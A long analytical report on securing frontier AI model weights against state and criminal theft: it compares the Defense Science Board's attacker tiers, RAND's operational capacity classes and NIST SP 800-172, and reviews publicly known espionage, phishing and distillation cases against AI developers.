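Decoys and a security operations center can still be worth paying for when a developer expects a Tier VI attacker, even if nobody can fully defend against one. According to the Defense Science Board, top-tier states use the lowest level of technique that will achieve their objective, and they hide among the mass of lesser attacks to avoid exposing their best methods.

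A case from 2008 shows how low that level can be. An attacker compromised classified Pentagon networks with software the board considers sophisticated enough for Tier IV. The software arrived on an infected flash drive that a well-meaning service member had probably carried from an unclassified machine to a classified one. Similarly, if a developer's ordinary defenses are poor, a Tier VI state could take its weights with Tier I methods.

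Good ordinary defenses also make skilled intruders easier to find, because analysts spend less time cleaning up minor infections. The Defense Science Board cites large defense contractors that improved their security after a series of advanced attacks in 2005. They divided their networks, monitored them around the clock and reported failed audits to their boards of directors. They still could not stop every mid- or high-tier attack, and a few low-tier ones got through. But attacking them took more resources than before, and their staff had more time to hunt for intruders.

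This answer is fairly strong, but it suits the Pentagon better than an AI developer. The board wanted to raise the cost of each top-tier operation so that adversaries could afford fewer of them. That helps an organization with thousands of systems, because the attacker will then leave most of them alone. A developer may have only one thing that a foreign intelligence service badly wants. If the service makes that its top target, raising the cost of other operations doesn't help. The developer is protected only if the attack would cost more than the service is willing to spend even on a top priority.

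Forcing an attacker to use higher-tier methods also has a drawback, because those methods tend to be harder to notice. For example, a recruited engineer who opens files as part of the job sets off fewer alarms than a clumsy phishing campaign. A developer that sees fewer attempted break-ins may have discouraged its attackers, or it may have driven them to methods that are harder to detect.

### An imagined campaign

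Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the weights of a company's newest model, and the company has adopted the enhanced requirements in full.

The service begins with phishing emails and a search for unpatched machines. This costs almost nothing, and the attempts look like any criminal's. Trained employees report the emails and the search finds no unpatched machines, so the service loses a few weeks.

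The service then uses a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, to take over an employee's laptop. The company's network is divided into segments, which may slow the operators' search for the weights, and they open a decoy file while looking for a way from one segment to the next. The company's analysts disconnect the laptop, study the malicious software and report the flaw to the maker, who fixes it for all its customers. The service can no longer rely on that vulnerability against any target that installs the update. If the company shares what it learned, other victims may recognize the same tools on their own systems. The Defense Science Board calls offensive cyber operations a "fragile capability" for reasons like these: defenders can usually remove an implant easily once they find it, and even a routine upgrade can close a way in overnight.

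The service now has to consider the methods of Tiers V and VI, such as recruiting an engineer who works with the weights or tampering with equipment the company has ordered. According to the board, gaining access to a military target from scratch can take months or years, and a well-defended company might take about as long. The work occupies specialists the service could use elsewhere. It may also put officers and recruits at risk of arrest, and exposure would cause far more diplomatic trouble than a blocked email.

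The theft is still possible, but the enhanced requirements have turned it from a cheap operation of a few weeks into an expensive one that would take perhaps a year or more and have a real chance of failing. The delay alone is valuable when a model becomes outdated within months, although a recruited engineer would probably have access to its successor too.

The campaign could easily go better for the service, since a careful team might never touch the decoy. A service also need not use the tiers' methods in order. If it already has a willing source inside the company, using that source may be the easiest method available, even though the board associates it with Tier VI.

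### Later use and the age of the scale

The board's tiers are one of several schemes for describing attackers. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), prepared for the Department of Homeland Security, surveys such schemes and presents a representative framework.

The task force finished collecting information in August 2012, before SP 800-171 existed, and the link it drew between money and skill is the part of its scale most likely to be outdated. The Defense Science Board noted even then that low-tier attackers could use sophisticated tools that others had built and exposed, and that states could lend their capabilities to outside groups. If automated tools make new flaws cheap to find, a small group could do work the scale assigns to a well-funded team. The distinction between known, discovered and created vulnerabilities should stay useful longer because it does not depend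 on cost.

Some cases did not fit the scale even in 2013. Criminals were already installing altered card readers on cash machines, although the board otherwise treats modified hardware as the work of states. Lynn's memorandum commissioning the study mentions someone who copied thousands of classified documents onto CDs labeled as music. Such a person needs no budget and little technical skill, because the employer has already granted the access. None of the six tiers describes this kind of attacker, which is a serious omission for a company whose researchers handle model weights every day.

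The tiers also describe actors, so they indicate little about how much effort an actor will devote to a particular target. A Tier VI state that assigns three junior operators to an AI company is still Tier VI, but the company faces a threat much closer to Tier III. RAND's classes avoid this problem by grading the operation rather than the actor.

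## RAND's five classes of attacking operation and how they line up with SP 800-172

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) divides attacks on AI developers into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers an amateur working for a few days, and OC5 covers a state that assigns about 1,000 experts to one target for years. The report estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each of 38 methods of stealing model weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors wrote it for security teams at AI companies and the policymakers who deal with them. They placed SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 on the scale but not SP 800-172, whose position can be roughly inferred from the other two.

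### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts and read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialized in insider threats.

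RAND normally listed a method of attack, or "attack vector", only if it had succeeded in a real case. It also listed methods that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, several of them specific to AI. It included a few advanced methods because several experts said states had used them in cases that are not public, so readers can't check that evidence.

The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or stealing passwords. The other five cover AI-specific attacks, access to hard-to-reach data and networks, physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. The list extends to "military takeover" but leaves out attacks that damage a model without helping anyone steal it, such as poisoning its training data.

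The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class. RAND showed them its tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or verbal answers, so RAND calls the final scores a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It disregarded claims that known cases disproved, such as a claim that a class could not do something its members had already done.

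### The five classes

The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
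| OC3: cybercrime syndicates | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: insider threats | Employees with much less expertise than a syndicate | Not specified | Much less than a syndicate's | Access to sensitive resources, as a senior researcher might have |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
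| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The same state resources, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each class includes the capacities of those below it. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

The budgets cover only what the attacker spends on the operation itself. OC4's budget works out at $100,000 per person for the year, which might barely pay the salaries of experienced specialists. Much of the operation's strength must therefore come from things the state already has, such as a stock of software vulnerabilities or an intercepted cable. RAND warns defenders about this when they measure their safety by the price of an attack. A way of taking over a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy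 or develop, but a state that has already paid for it can reuse it for very little.

### Why RAND grades operations

The Defense Science Board's tiers describe an attacker's capability, whereas RAND's classes describe how much an attacker commits to one operation. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. Similarly, a skilled criminal group's attack on a low-priority target counts as OC2, and an experienced hacker's random attacks on the whole internet count as OC1.

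Suppose a foreign intelligence service treats an AI company as one of a hundred routine targets and assigns 100 people to it for a year. The company then trains a model that the foreign country's leaders consider decisive, so they make the company a top priority. The service now has ten times the staff and up to a hundred times the money for the operation. The company's defenses are the same as before, and it may have no way of knowing that it has become a higher priority.

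A developer therefore has to estimate how much a state wants its weights, as well as how capable the state is. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that stealing weights saves a thief at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more once talent and infrastructure are included. A $10 million OC4 operation would cost far less than that. An OC5 operation that spent its full $1 billion budget would be harder to justify on savings alone, so the state would probably need another reason, such as a shortage of chips for training its own model or a military use for the stolen one.

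Classifying operations is more useful for assessing risk than ranking countries, but it is harder to apply, because public reports can show a company which states are good at hacking but usually not what priority those states give to attacking that company.

### What the scores mean

RAND scores each vector's chance of success from 1 to 5. A 1 means up to 20 percent, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent.

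The estimates assume that the target is an average technology company with only widely available protections, so the chance of success against a company that has adopted SP 800-172 should be lower for many vectors. "Success" means that the method brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft still needs several other steps. The scores also take into account whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given its cost and risk. Military takeover gets only a 2 for OC5, presumably because few states would be willing to send soldiers into a foreign data center.

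The first four rows below show some of the sharpest changes from OC3 to OC5. The last two are there for contrast.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement: getting an agent hired by the company | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Evading physical access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Organizational leverage: presumably pressure through investors or others with influence over the company | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
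| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Social engineering | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

The first three depend more on people and institutions than on code. An agent who applies for a research job needs the right skills, a believable career and a sponsor willing to wait years for results. A state can provide these much more easily than a criminal group can.

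RAND gives an OC3 operation a 60–80 percent chance of finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, so a good criminal group can plausibly obtain one previously unknown flaw. Only the state operations are likely to have a large supply. That supply lets a state switch to another flaw after a defender finds and fixes one, whereas a group with no other has to start again.

The chance of digitally breaking into a network with no connection to the outside world is 20–40 percent for both OC3 and OC4, then rises to 60–80 percent for OC5. Isolating the weights might therefore help a lot against a state's routine operations but much less against its top-priority ones.

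Of the 38 attack vectors, OC1 attackers have at least a 60 percent chance of success on none, OC2 on two, OC3 on 13, OC4 on 18 and OC5 on 29. The two largest increases, from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, come where the budget rises a hundredfold. The OC3 figure somewhat overstates what any single OC3 attacker can do, because RAND scored each vector for whichever kind of OC3 attacker was best at it. The class includes both disgruntled researchers and ransomware gangs, and each can do things the other can't.

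### How far to trust the scores

The scores are expert judgments, not measured success rates. RAND's experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and about the three lower classes. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, supply chains, human intelligence, and what OC4 and OC5 operations can do, and they also differed over zero-days at scale. The experts therefore agreed least about the vectors that most clearly separate the top classes.

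RAND considers it prudent to assume that the threat could be greater than the scores suggest. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. This claim is believable, but outsiders cannot check it. If it is true, published cases make defenders look more successful than they are.

RAND's treatment of the lowest score is harder to defend. RAND describes a vector with a score of 1 as likely infeasible and uses scores above 1 to decide the security level at which a defense should begin, but a score of 1 allows up to a 20 percent chance of success. If five attackers each had an independent 20 percent chance, at least one would succeed about two times in three. Real attempts on the same company are not independent, but a developer that cannot get its weights back after a theft shouldn't treat a 20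 percent chance as zero.

The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors, including social engineering and all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very quickly. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI available in April 2026 made offensive hacking far more accessible than 2025 language models did, even to people without special expertise. In RAND's previous experiment, AI assistance gave participants no statistically significant advantage. The 2024 scores for OC1 and OC2 are therefore probably too low for some kinds of hacking. AI agents are less likely to have changed the scores for armed break-ins or planted employees.

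*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting the techniques behind AI models, reprints all five class definitions unchanged, but its results differ a great deal from the 2024 scores. Its 20 experts rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs, whereas in 2024 bribery scored only 1 for OC1 and OC2. Most of the difference probably comes from what is being stolen, since an employee can reveal a training technique in conversation but not a terabyte of weights.

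Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is somewhere between the two. A company can lock away an engineering drawing as a file, but the drawing is small enough to photograph with a phone. An attacker of a given class might therefore find a contractor's drawings easier to steal than a developer's weights, even if both organizations had the same defenses.

### Tiers, classes and requirements side by side

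The next table is an inference from the definitions of the two scales and from what NIST's requirements do. "Baseline" means SP 800-171. "Enhanced" means the baseline plus every requirement in SP 800-172, which is more than most contracts would require. "Holds" means the defenses would probably stop most operations of that class.

| Class | Closest DSB tier | Baseline | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
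| OC1 | I, sometimes II | Mostly holds | Holds |
| OC2 | II, sometimes III | Uncertain | Mostly holds |
| OC3, outside group | III to IV | Falls short | Mostly holds |
| OC3, insider | None | Falls short | Uncertain |
| OC4 | IV to VI | Falls short | Uncertain |
| OC5 | VI | Falls short | Falls short, but raises the attacker's costs |

The baseline should work against an OC2 attacker (a lone professional) who relies on known flaws. But RAND estimates that an OC2 attacker has a 20–40 percent chance of finding and using a zero-day against an ordinary company, and the baseline does much less to stop an attacker who is already inside.

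The enhanced requirement for two-person approval, if applied to transfers of the weights, may stop an OC3 insider acting alone. This depends on how the company defines a transfer and whether researchers can reach the weights in other ways during their normal work.

The enhanced requirements in SP 800-172 include network segmentation, decoys and a security operations center, which would make it harder for an OC4 team to complete a break-in over the network. OC4 teams also have specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, and the requirements offer much less protection against them.

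OC4 spans the widest range of tiers in the table because the two scales divide state activity differently. A single OC4 team can discover vulnerabilities itself (Tier IV), tamper with products (Tier V) and recruit spies (Tier VI).

OC5 is also an imperfect match for Tier VI. The Defense Science Board distinguished Tier VI states by their ability to run many demanding operations at once, which on RAND's scale corresponds to more than 100 OC4 operations a year. In an OC5 operation, the same state concentrates its resources on one target, and the board had no separate tier for that. A Tier VI state can also run operations of any lower class, so a row in the table does not mean that the tier always attacks with the class listed beside it.

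The two scales also measure money differently. The board's figure of billions of dollars is the cost of becoming a Tier V or VI attacker. RAND's $1 billion limit for OC5 covers one operation by a state that has already made that investment.

The two scales match worst for insiders, whose classifications can differ even when they copy the same file from the same desk. An employee who steals weights out of resentment is in OC3 but has no tier. An employee who takes a bribe from a criminal group is also in OC3, because RAND gives that class a 60–80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery, but the board associates recruiting people with Tier VI. An agent trained and placed in the company by a foreign service belongs to OC4 or OC5 on RAND's scale and Tier VI on the board's.

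Supply chains cause a similar problem. The board attributed product tampering only to states, but RAND gives OC3 a 60–80 percent chance of getting closer to the weights through the services and equipment a company uses. RAND's category also covers attacks through software services, which criminals can carry out, and this may explain part of the difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered hardware tampering much harder than software tampering for the two lowest classes.

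### Where SP 800-172 stops

The protection from the enhanced requirements most plausibly ends between OC3 and OC4. A developer that adopted all of them should be able to withstand most criminal groups. It could also make a state's routine operations slower and riskier, but it should not count on stopping them.

RAND's security levels are the best evidence of how its classes line up with SP 800-172, because each level lists measures meant to withstand the class of the same number. Security level 3 includes SP 800-171 and, as a future step, CMMC Level 3, which contains the 24 enhanced requirements the Pentagon selected from SP 800-172. It also includes many other measures, so RAND treats the Pentagon's selection as only part of a defense against OC3. Several measures the Pentagon left out, such as decoys and approval by more than one person, also have counterparts at RAND's level 3. For level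 4, RAND uses a different federal standard, FedRAMP High, which applies to cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data.

Someone could reasonably place SP 800-172 higher, because it assumes an APT will sometimes get in. An OC4 team may have a dozen zero-days, but after using one it still has to find the weights, avoid the decoys and move a terabyte of data out of the building without setting off an alarm. Revision 3 adds more defenses that work after a break-in, and in the 2025 draft NIST presented the new requirements as support for cyber resiliency. A few of RAND's experts thought the level 3 measures were enough to protect against every class of attacker, and a company that follows SP 800-172 in full has many of those measures.

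This argument holds for network attacks. But RAND already expects defenders at level 3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access, whether because they are insiders, have zero-days or have studied the system for longer than its developers. Planning for a breach is therefore part of withstanding OC3, and does not by itself show that a catalogue is adequate against OC4. It also helps less against an agent whom the developer has hired and given access to the place where the weights are kept.

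The first argument for a lower placement is that agencies may not select every requirement in the catalogue. In the abstract of the final Revision 3, Pillitteri and Ross write that there is "no expectation" that they will. RAND points out that stronger defenses against one category of attack do not make up for gaps in another. For example, a contractor with excellent network monitoring but no enhanced physical protection might stop hackers from stealing files that a burglar could still take.

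Full adoption would answer that objection but still leave some vectors without a dedicated requirement. None of the 17 families concerns who owns or finances the company, so organizational leverage is largely outside the catalogue. The two physical protection requirements in the 2025 draft do not cover side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. NIST also did not design the catalogue for model distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on the answers the original gives to ordinary customers.

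Some of these gaps are more serious than others. RAND gives an OC4 operation a 20–40 percent chance of succeeding through side channels or distillation, but a 40–60 percent chance through organizational leverage. For an OC5 operation, the chances rise to 40–60 percent and over 80 percent, respectively. The missing requirements therefore leave a developer somewhat exposed to a state's routine operations, and much more exposed if the state makes the company a top priority.

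Where SP 800-172 falls on RAND's scale depends on the attacker's route. A developer that adopts all the enhanced requirements has a reasonable chance against a purely digital OC4 operation. If the same operation uses a planted employee or a team that can get past the guards, the requirements probably do little better than they would against OC3, and could do worse if an insider already has the necessary access. CMMC Level 3 is weaker against both kinds of operation.

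OC5 is much less open to argument. RAND judged in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible" for anyone. Some of its experts doubted that any system could ever seriously hinder these attackers.

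## What is publicly known of state operations against AI developers

As of December 2026, no government or AI developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading commercial model. The known cases are smaller: a break-in at OpenAI's internal forum, some phishing, and a long espionage operation against research institutions. American officials also accuse Chinese companies of copying the behavior of American models through ordinary customer accounts. None of these activities clearly required an OC5 operation, RAND's category for a top-priority effort by one of the most capable states.

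### The known cases

The main case tried in court involved an insider. In early 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets. The evidence in the hacking cases is weaker, consisting of company statements or press reports. The last column of the table is an inference from the few public technical details.

| Target and date | Suspected attacker | What the attacker got | Evidence | Class of operation needed |
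|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Canadian research institutions, September 2023 to November 2025 | UNC6508, a group linked to the Chinese state | Research data; AI was one of several subjects | Investigation by a security team | Probably OC3 or above |
| OpenAI employees' email, 2024 | A group that OpenAI suspected was based in China | Nothing, according to OpenAI | Company disclosure | OC2 might be enough |
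| American specialists in AI policy, from April 2025 or earlier | TA419, a group aligned with China | No confirmed theft | Report by a security company | OC2 might be enough |
| Companies in North America and Europe that use AI, April to June 2026 | Extortion gangs | Models, prompts, source code and research | Investigation by a security team | OC3 |
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | A private individual, in OpenAI's view | Details of how its technology was designed | Two unnamed sources in the press | Unknown, perhaps OC2 |

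The forum break-in is the only one of these cases in which an outsider is known to have taken secrets from a leading AI developer. A New York Times article, which Malaysia's Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), relies on two people familiar with the incident. The hacker read discussions in which employees talked about OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government and did not consider the break-in a threat to national security.

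The public can't check that belief, since OpenAI has not explained it. The break-in is fairly well supported. OpenAI's head of security and a spokesperson both spoke to the newspaper, and the article contains no denial from either. The break-in also shows a weakness in protecting only the weights. A developer that applied the enhanced requirements only to a security domain around its model servers would have left this forum outside that domain.

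UNC6508 comes closest to what NIST means by an advanced persistent threat. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* reports that Google found the group had secretly taken data for more than a year before anyone detected it. The group sought material on AI, military strategy, drones, cyber warfare and medicine. Google did not name the victims, which were academic, medical and military institutions, so nothing public connects the campaign to a commercial developer. But a group that can stay hidden in a military research institution for a year might well be able to do the same at a technology company.

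State-linked phishing has targeted the staff of AI companies at least once. OpenAI disclosed in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group had sent malware to employees' personal and work addresses, and said the attempt had failed. RBC-Ukraine's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* describes how hackers in the later TA419 campaign created a fake account for an Anthropic executive in February 2026 and asked a think tank analyst for feedback on the military use of Anthropic's model Claude. They also posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and invited lawyers to join a fictitious advisory committee.

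Proofpoint, the security company that found the campaign, attributes it to a group backed by the Chinese government because the targets match Beijing's interests. That reason is plausible but not strong, because a private contractor or another government might be interested in the same people. China routinely denies such accusations.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that gangs stole proprietary models and source code from technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies, and threatened to publish them unless the victims paid. These models were presumably smaller and less well protected than a leading developer's. Still, criminals now consider models worth stealing, and a state that wanted one could hire such criminals to steal it.

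### Official and company statements about targeting

Google's two 2026 reports are the most informative, because Google investigates break-ins at many other organizations and also develops leading models. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) stated that during 2025 the group had observed no direct attacks on frontier models by the APTs it tracks. In September, the group reported that a range of attackers, including state-sponsored espionage groups, had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June. CNN (2026) quotes the group's conclusion that AI assets "from model weights to cloud compute quotas" are high-value targets.

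The change may be smaller than it seems, because the February statement was about attacks on frontier models, whereas the September finding also covers AI research at hospitals, universities and military institutions. UNC6508 was stealing such research for most of 2025, which doesn't contradict Google's February statement. That statement also covers only the groups Google tracks and the attacks it noticed.

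Other security companies report a similar trend with less detail. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* cites CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. The company counted 38 percent more China-linked activity in 2025 than in 2024. It also found that one group had tried common passwords at more than 340 organizations, with technology firms among the most affected. With that many targets, an AI company could easily be among them without being singled out.

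American officials have made broader claims and given less evidence. The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks* quotes an FBI official, who briefed reporters anonymously, as saying that foreign actors were "increasingly targeting and collecting against U.S. companies" to obtain AI technology. The official was also worried that these actors might tamper with commercial AI software.

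At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on July 21, 2026, several former officials argued that the government should do more to protect AI companies from spies. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports their arguments but no specific operation. The officials have seen classified evidence in past jobs, so their judgment deserves some weight, but they were describing what a sensible adversary would do.

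In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Banks's office published the text in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026). As evidence of the threat, the senators cited the Google conviction and a 2025 report on how China might pressure researchers who have family there. They asked each company to say by May 26 whether it believed it could "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers, how many people had privileged access to the weights, and whether it would tell the government about a theft.

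### Distillation

Distilling a model means sending it a very large number of questions and training another model to respond in the same way. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but most forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

In February 2026, three American developers said others were doing this to them. Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, but attributed such attempts to companies and researchers around the world.

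The White House then took up the accusation in a memo of April 23, which blamed actors based mostly in China for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, which is a weaker charge than directing it.

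SP 800-172 is of little use against distillation, because its requirements mostly keep unauthorized people out of systems, and a distiller is a customer who has signed up, even if under a false name. A developer instead has to look for suspicious patterns among its customers, and can limit what its model reveals about its reasoning.

The companies accused of distillation probably did not have the weights of the models they were querying. A company that had Claude's weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, without thousands of fake accounts. This is only weak evidence that the weights have not been stolen, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model might not share it with commercial firms.

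### Which attackers the developers plan for

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of which attackers its security is and is not meant to stop. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted safeguards called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. Anthropic's report on the change describes the security safeguards as protecting model weights against "non-state threat actors".

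The policy behind the standard, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was more specific. It covered:

- hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organizations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, with some exceptions
- state programs that attack widely and don't single out the company

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard excluded state programs that specifically target the company, whether through new methods of attack or through insiders, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build attacks from zero-days. Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

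The standard is roughly a defense against OC3 on RAND's scale, with a gap concerning insiders. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is someone with a senior researcher's access, and a senior researcher with good technical skills might count as sophisticated. Readers have disagreed about whether "insider" includes the staff of cloud companies whose machines run Anthropic's models.

The policy left out targeted state programs on the grounds that the model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous. That argument is reasonable for chemical or biological weapons, which a capable state can already make, but much less convincing if the worry is that a rival state gets a valuable technology for almost nothing. Under SP 800-172, by contrast, a state's strong interest is a reason for more protection.

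Anthropic has since replaced this framework. When it announced version 3.0 in February 2026, it explained that the original framework required stricter safeguards, including against theft of model weights, once a model reached certain capabilities. It argued for the change partly because one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, and it cited RAND's view that protection against the top states would need help from national security agencies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The 2025 exclusions show how the company reasoned then and may not match what it is trying to withstand now.

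The clearest outside assessment of the other two leading developers is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report. It compares their commitments with RAND's security levels (SL1 to SL5). Google DeepMind planned to protect models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties at SL2, which is meant to stop lone professionals but not criminal syndicates or insiders. In Nevo's reading, OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

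Nevo was working from the early 2025 versions and arguing for a large government program, so his reading may be out of date and somewhat harsh. A published commitment is also only a minimum, and Google may protect its models far better than it has promised.

### Outside estimates of their protection

Two people with experience of AI companies' security have estimated where those companies stand on RAND's scale. In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish gave his "informed guess" that most were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that is trying to make SL5 possible. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving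 to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were well below the rest.

Both estimates are personal impressions. Thiergart pointed out that no company publishes its level, and neither speaker described an audit or a test. The speakers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they belong to the same small field and both drew on RAND's report, whose authors Ladish had consulted. The estimates may be too low for late 2026, since developers have had time to improve, but the same defenses may now protect less well because AI has made some kinds of hacking easier.

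Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own computers, including laptops. If that was true in 2025, an attacker targeting those companies would not have needed to break into a data center to steal the weights.

If the estimates were right, the typical leading developer in 2025 was still working toward SL3, which includes the baseline requirements, and fully adopting SP 800-172 would have considerably improved its security. The standard's shortcomings against OC4 and OC5 operations would have been a problem to address later.

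### What can be inferred from a thin record

The public learns of a state operation only if the victim notices it, works out who did it and tells someone. Each step can fail. UNC6508's victims took more than a year to notice. OpenAI told its staff about the forum break-in in April 2023, but the public heard about it 15 months later, from a newspaper. Clumsy phishing, by contrast, is routinely caught and reported. The public record therefore contains mostly operations of modest skill, regardless of what the most capable services are doing.

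Ladish argues that most state attacks are never detected. He cites leaked National Security Agency records that list targets, most of which have never appeared in public reports of attacks. This is decent evidence that a top service can keep its operations secret. But the records concern one country's service, and being on a target list does not mean an attack succeeded. A victim may also have detected an attack and not disclosed it.

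A little arithmetic shows how much the silence is worth. Let *p* be the probability someone gives to a theft of a certain developer's weights before considering the public record, and *q* the probability that such a theft would have become public by now. If nothing has become public, the probability of a theft falls to

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

Suppose *p* is 30 percent. If a theft had only a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the lack of public reports lowers the estimate to about 28 percent. If it had an 80 percent chance, the estimate falls to about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about *q*. People who think developers would notice a terabyte leaving their network have some reason to be reassured by the lack of reports, but people who think an OC5 team could hide it have very little.

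The absence of known thefts, however, is never a reason to raise the estimate. If it were taken to show how skilled the thieves are, nothing could ever count as evidence against a theft.

### Evidence that would tell more

The most practical way to learn about *q* is to stage thefts and see whether anyone notices. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and the credentials of real employees. If a developer caught these teams nearly every time, having no detected thefts on its record would be good evidence that none had happened, at least by the kinds of attack the teams had tried, but it would be almost no evidence if the teams regularly got the weights out unnoticed. Commercial testers can't fully substitute because they don't have a state's tools.

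Old logs would help too. A developer that keeps complete records of its outgoing traffic for two years, rather than deleting them after 30 days, can go back and search them when someone discovers a new intrusion method. A company's statement that it "has no evidence" of theft is therefore much more informative if the company also says what it searched and how far back.

The answers to the senators' questions could narrow the possibilities further. A company can monitor 50 people with access to its model weights much more easily than 2,000. The 72-hour reporting rule in Banks's October bill would help less, because a company can report only the thefts it notices.

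An American developer might also detect a theft by comparing the weights of its unpublished model with those of a model released by a foreign company. A close match would be unlikely to arise by chance. A similar style of answering would be much weaker evidence, since distillation can also produce it. If an intelligence service ran the stolen model only on its own machines, the developer would have nothing to compare, and the evidence would probably have to come from inside the service, through a defector or an intercepted message.

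## Undisclosed software vulnerabilities

A careful AI developer may have installed every available update, but an intelligence service attacking over the network can still use a zero-day, a flaw for which no update exists yet. How well the enhanced requirements protect the developer then depends partly on how many zero-days the attacker has. AI is making flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

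### From discovery to disclosure

A zero-day begins when someone finds a mistake in a program and realizes that an attacker could use it. That person may work for a state or for a company that sells such flaws. A programmer then writes an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to gain access. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) puts the median time to develop an exploit at 22 days.

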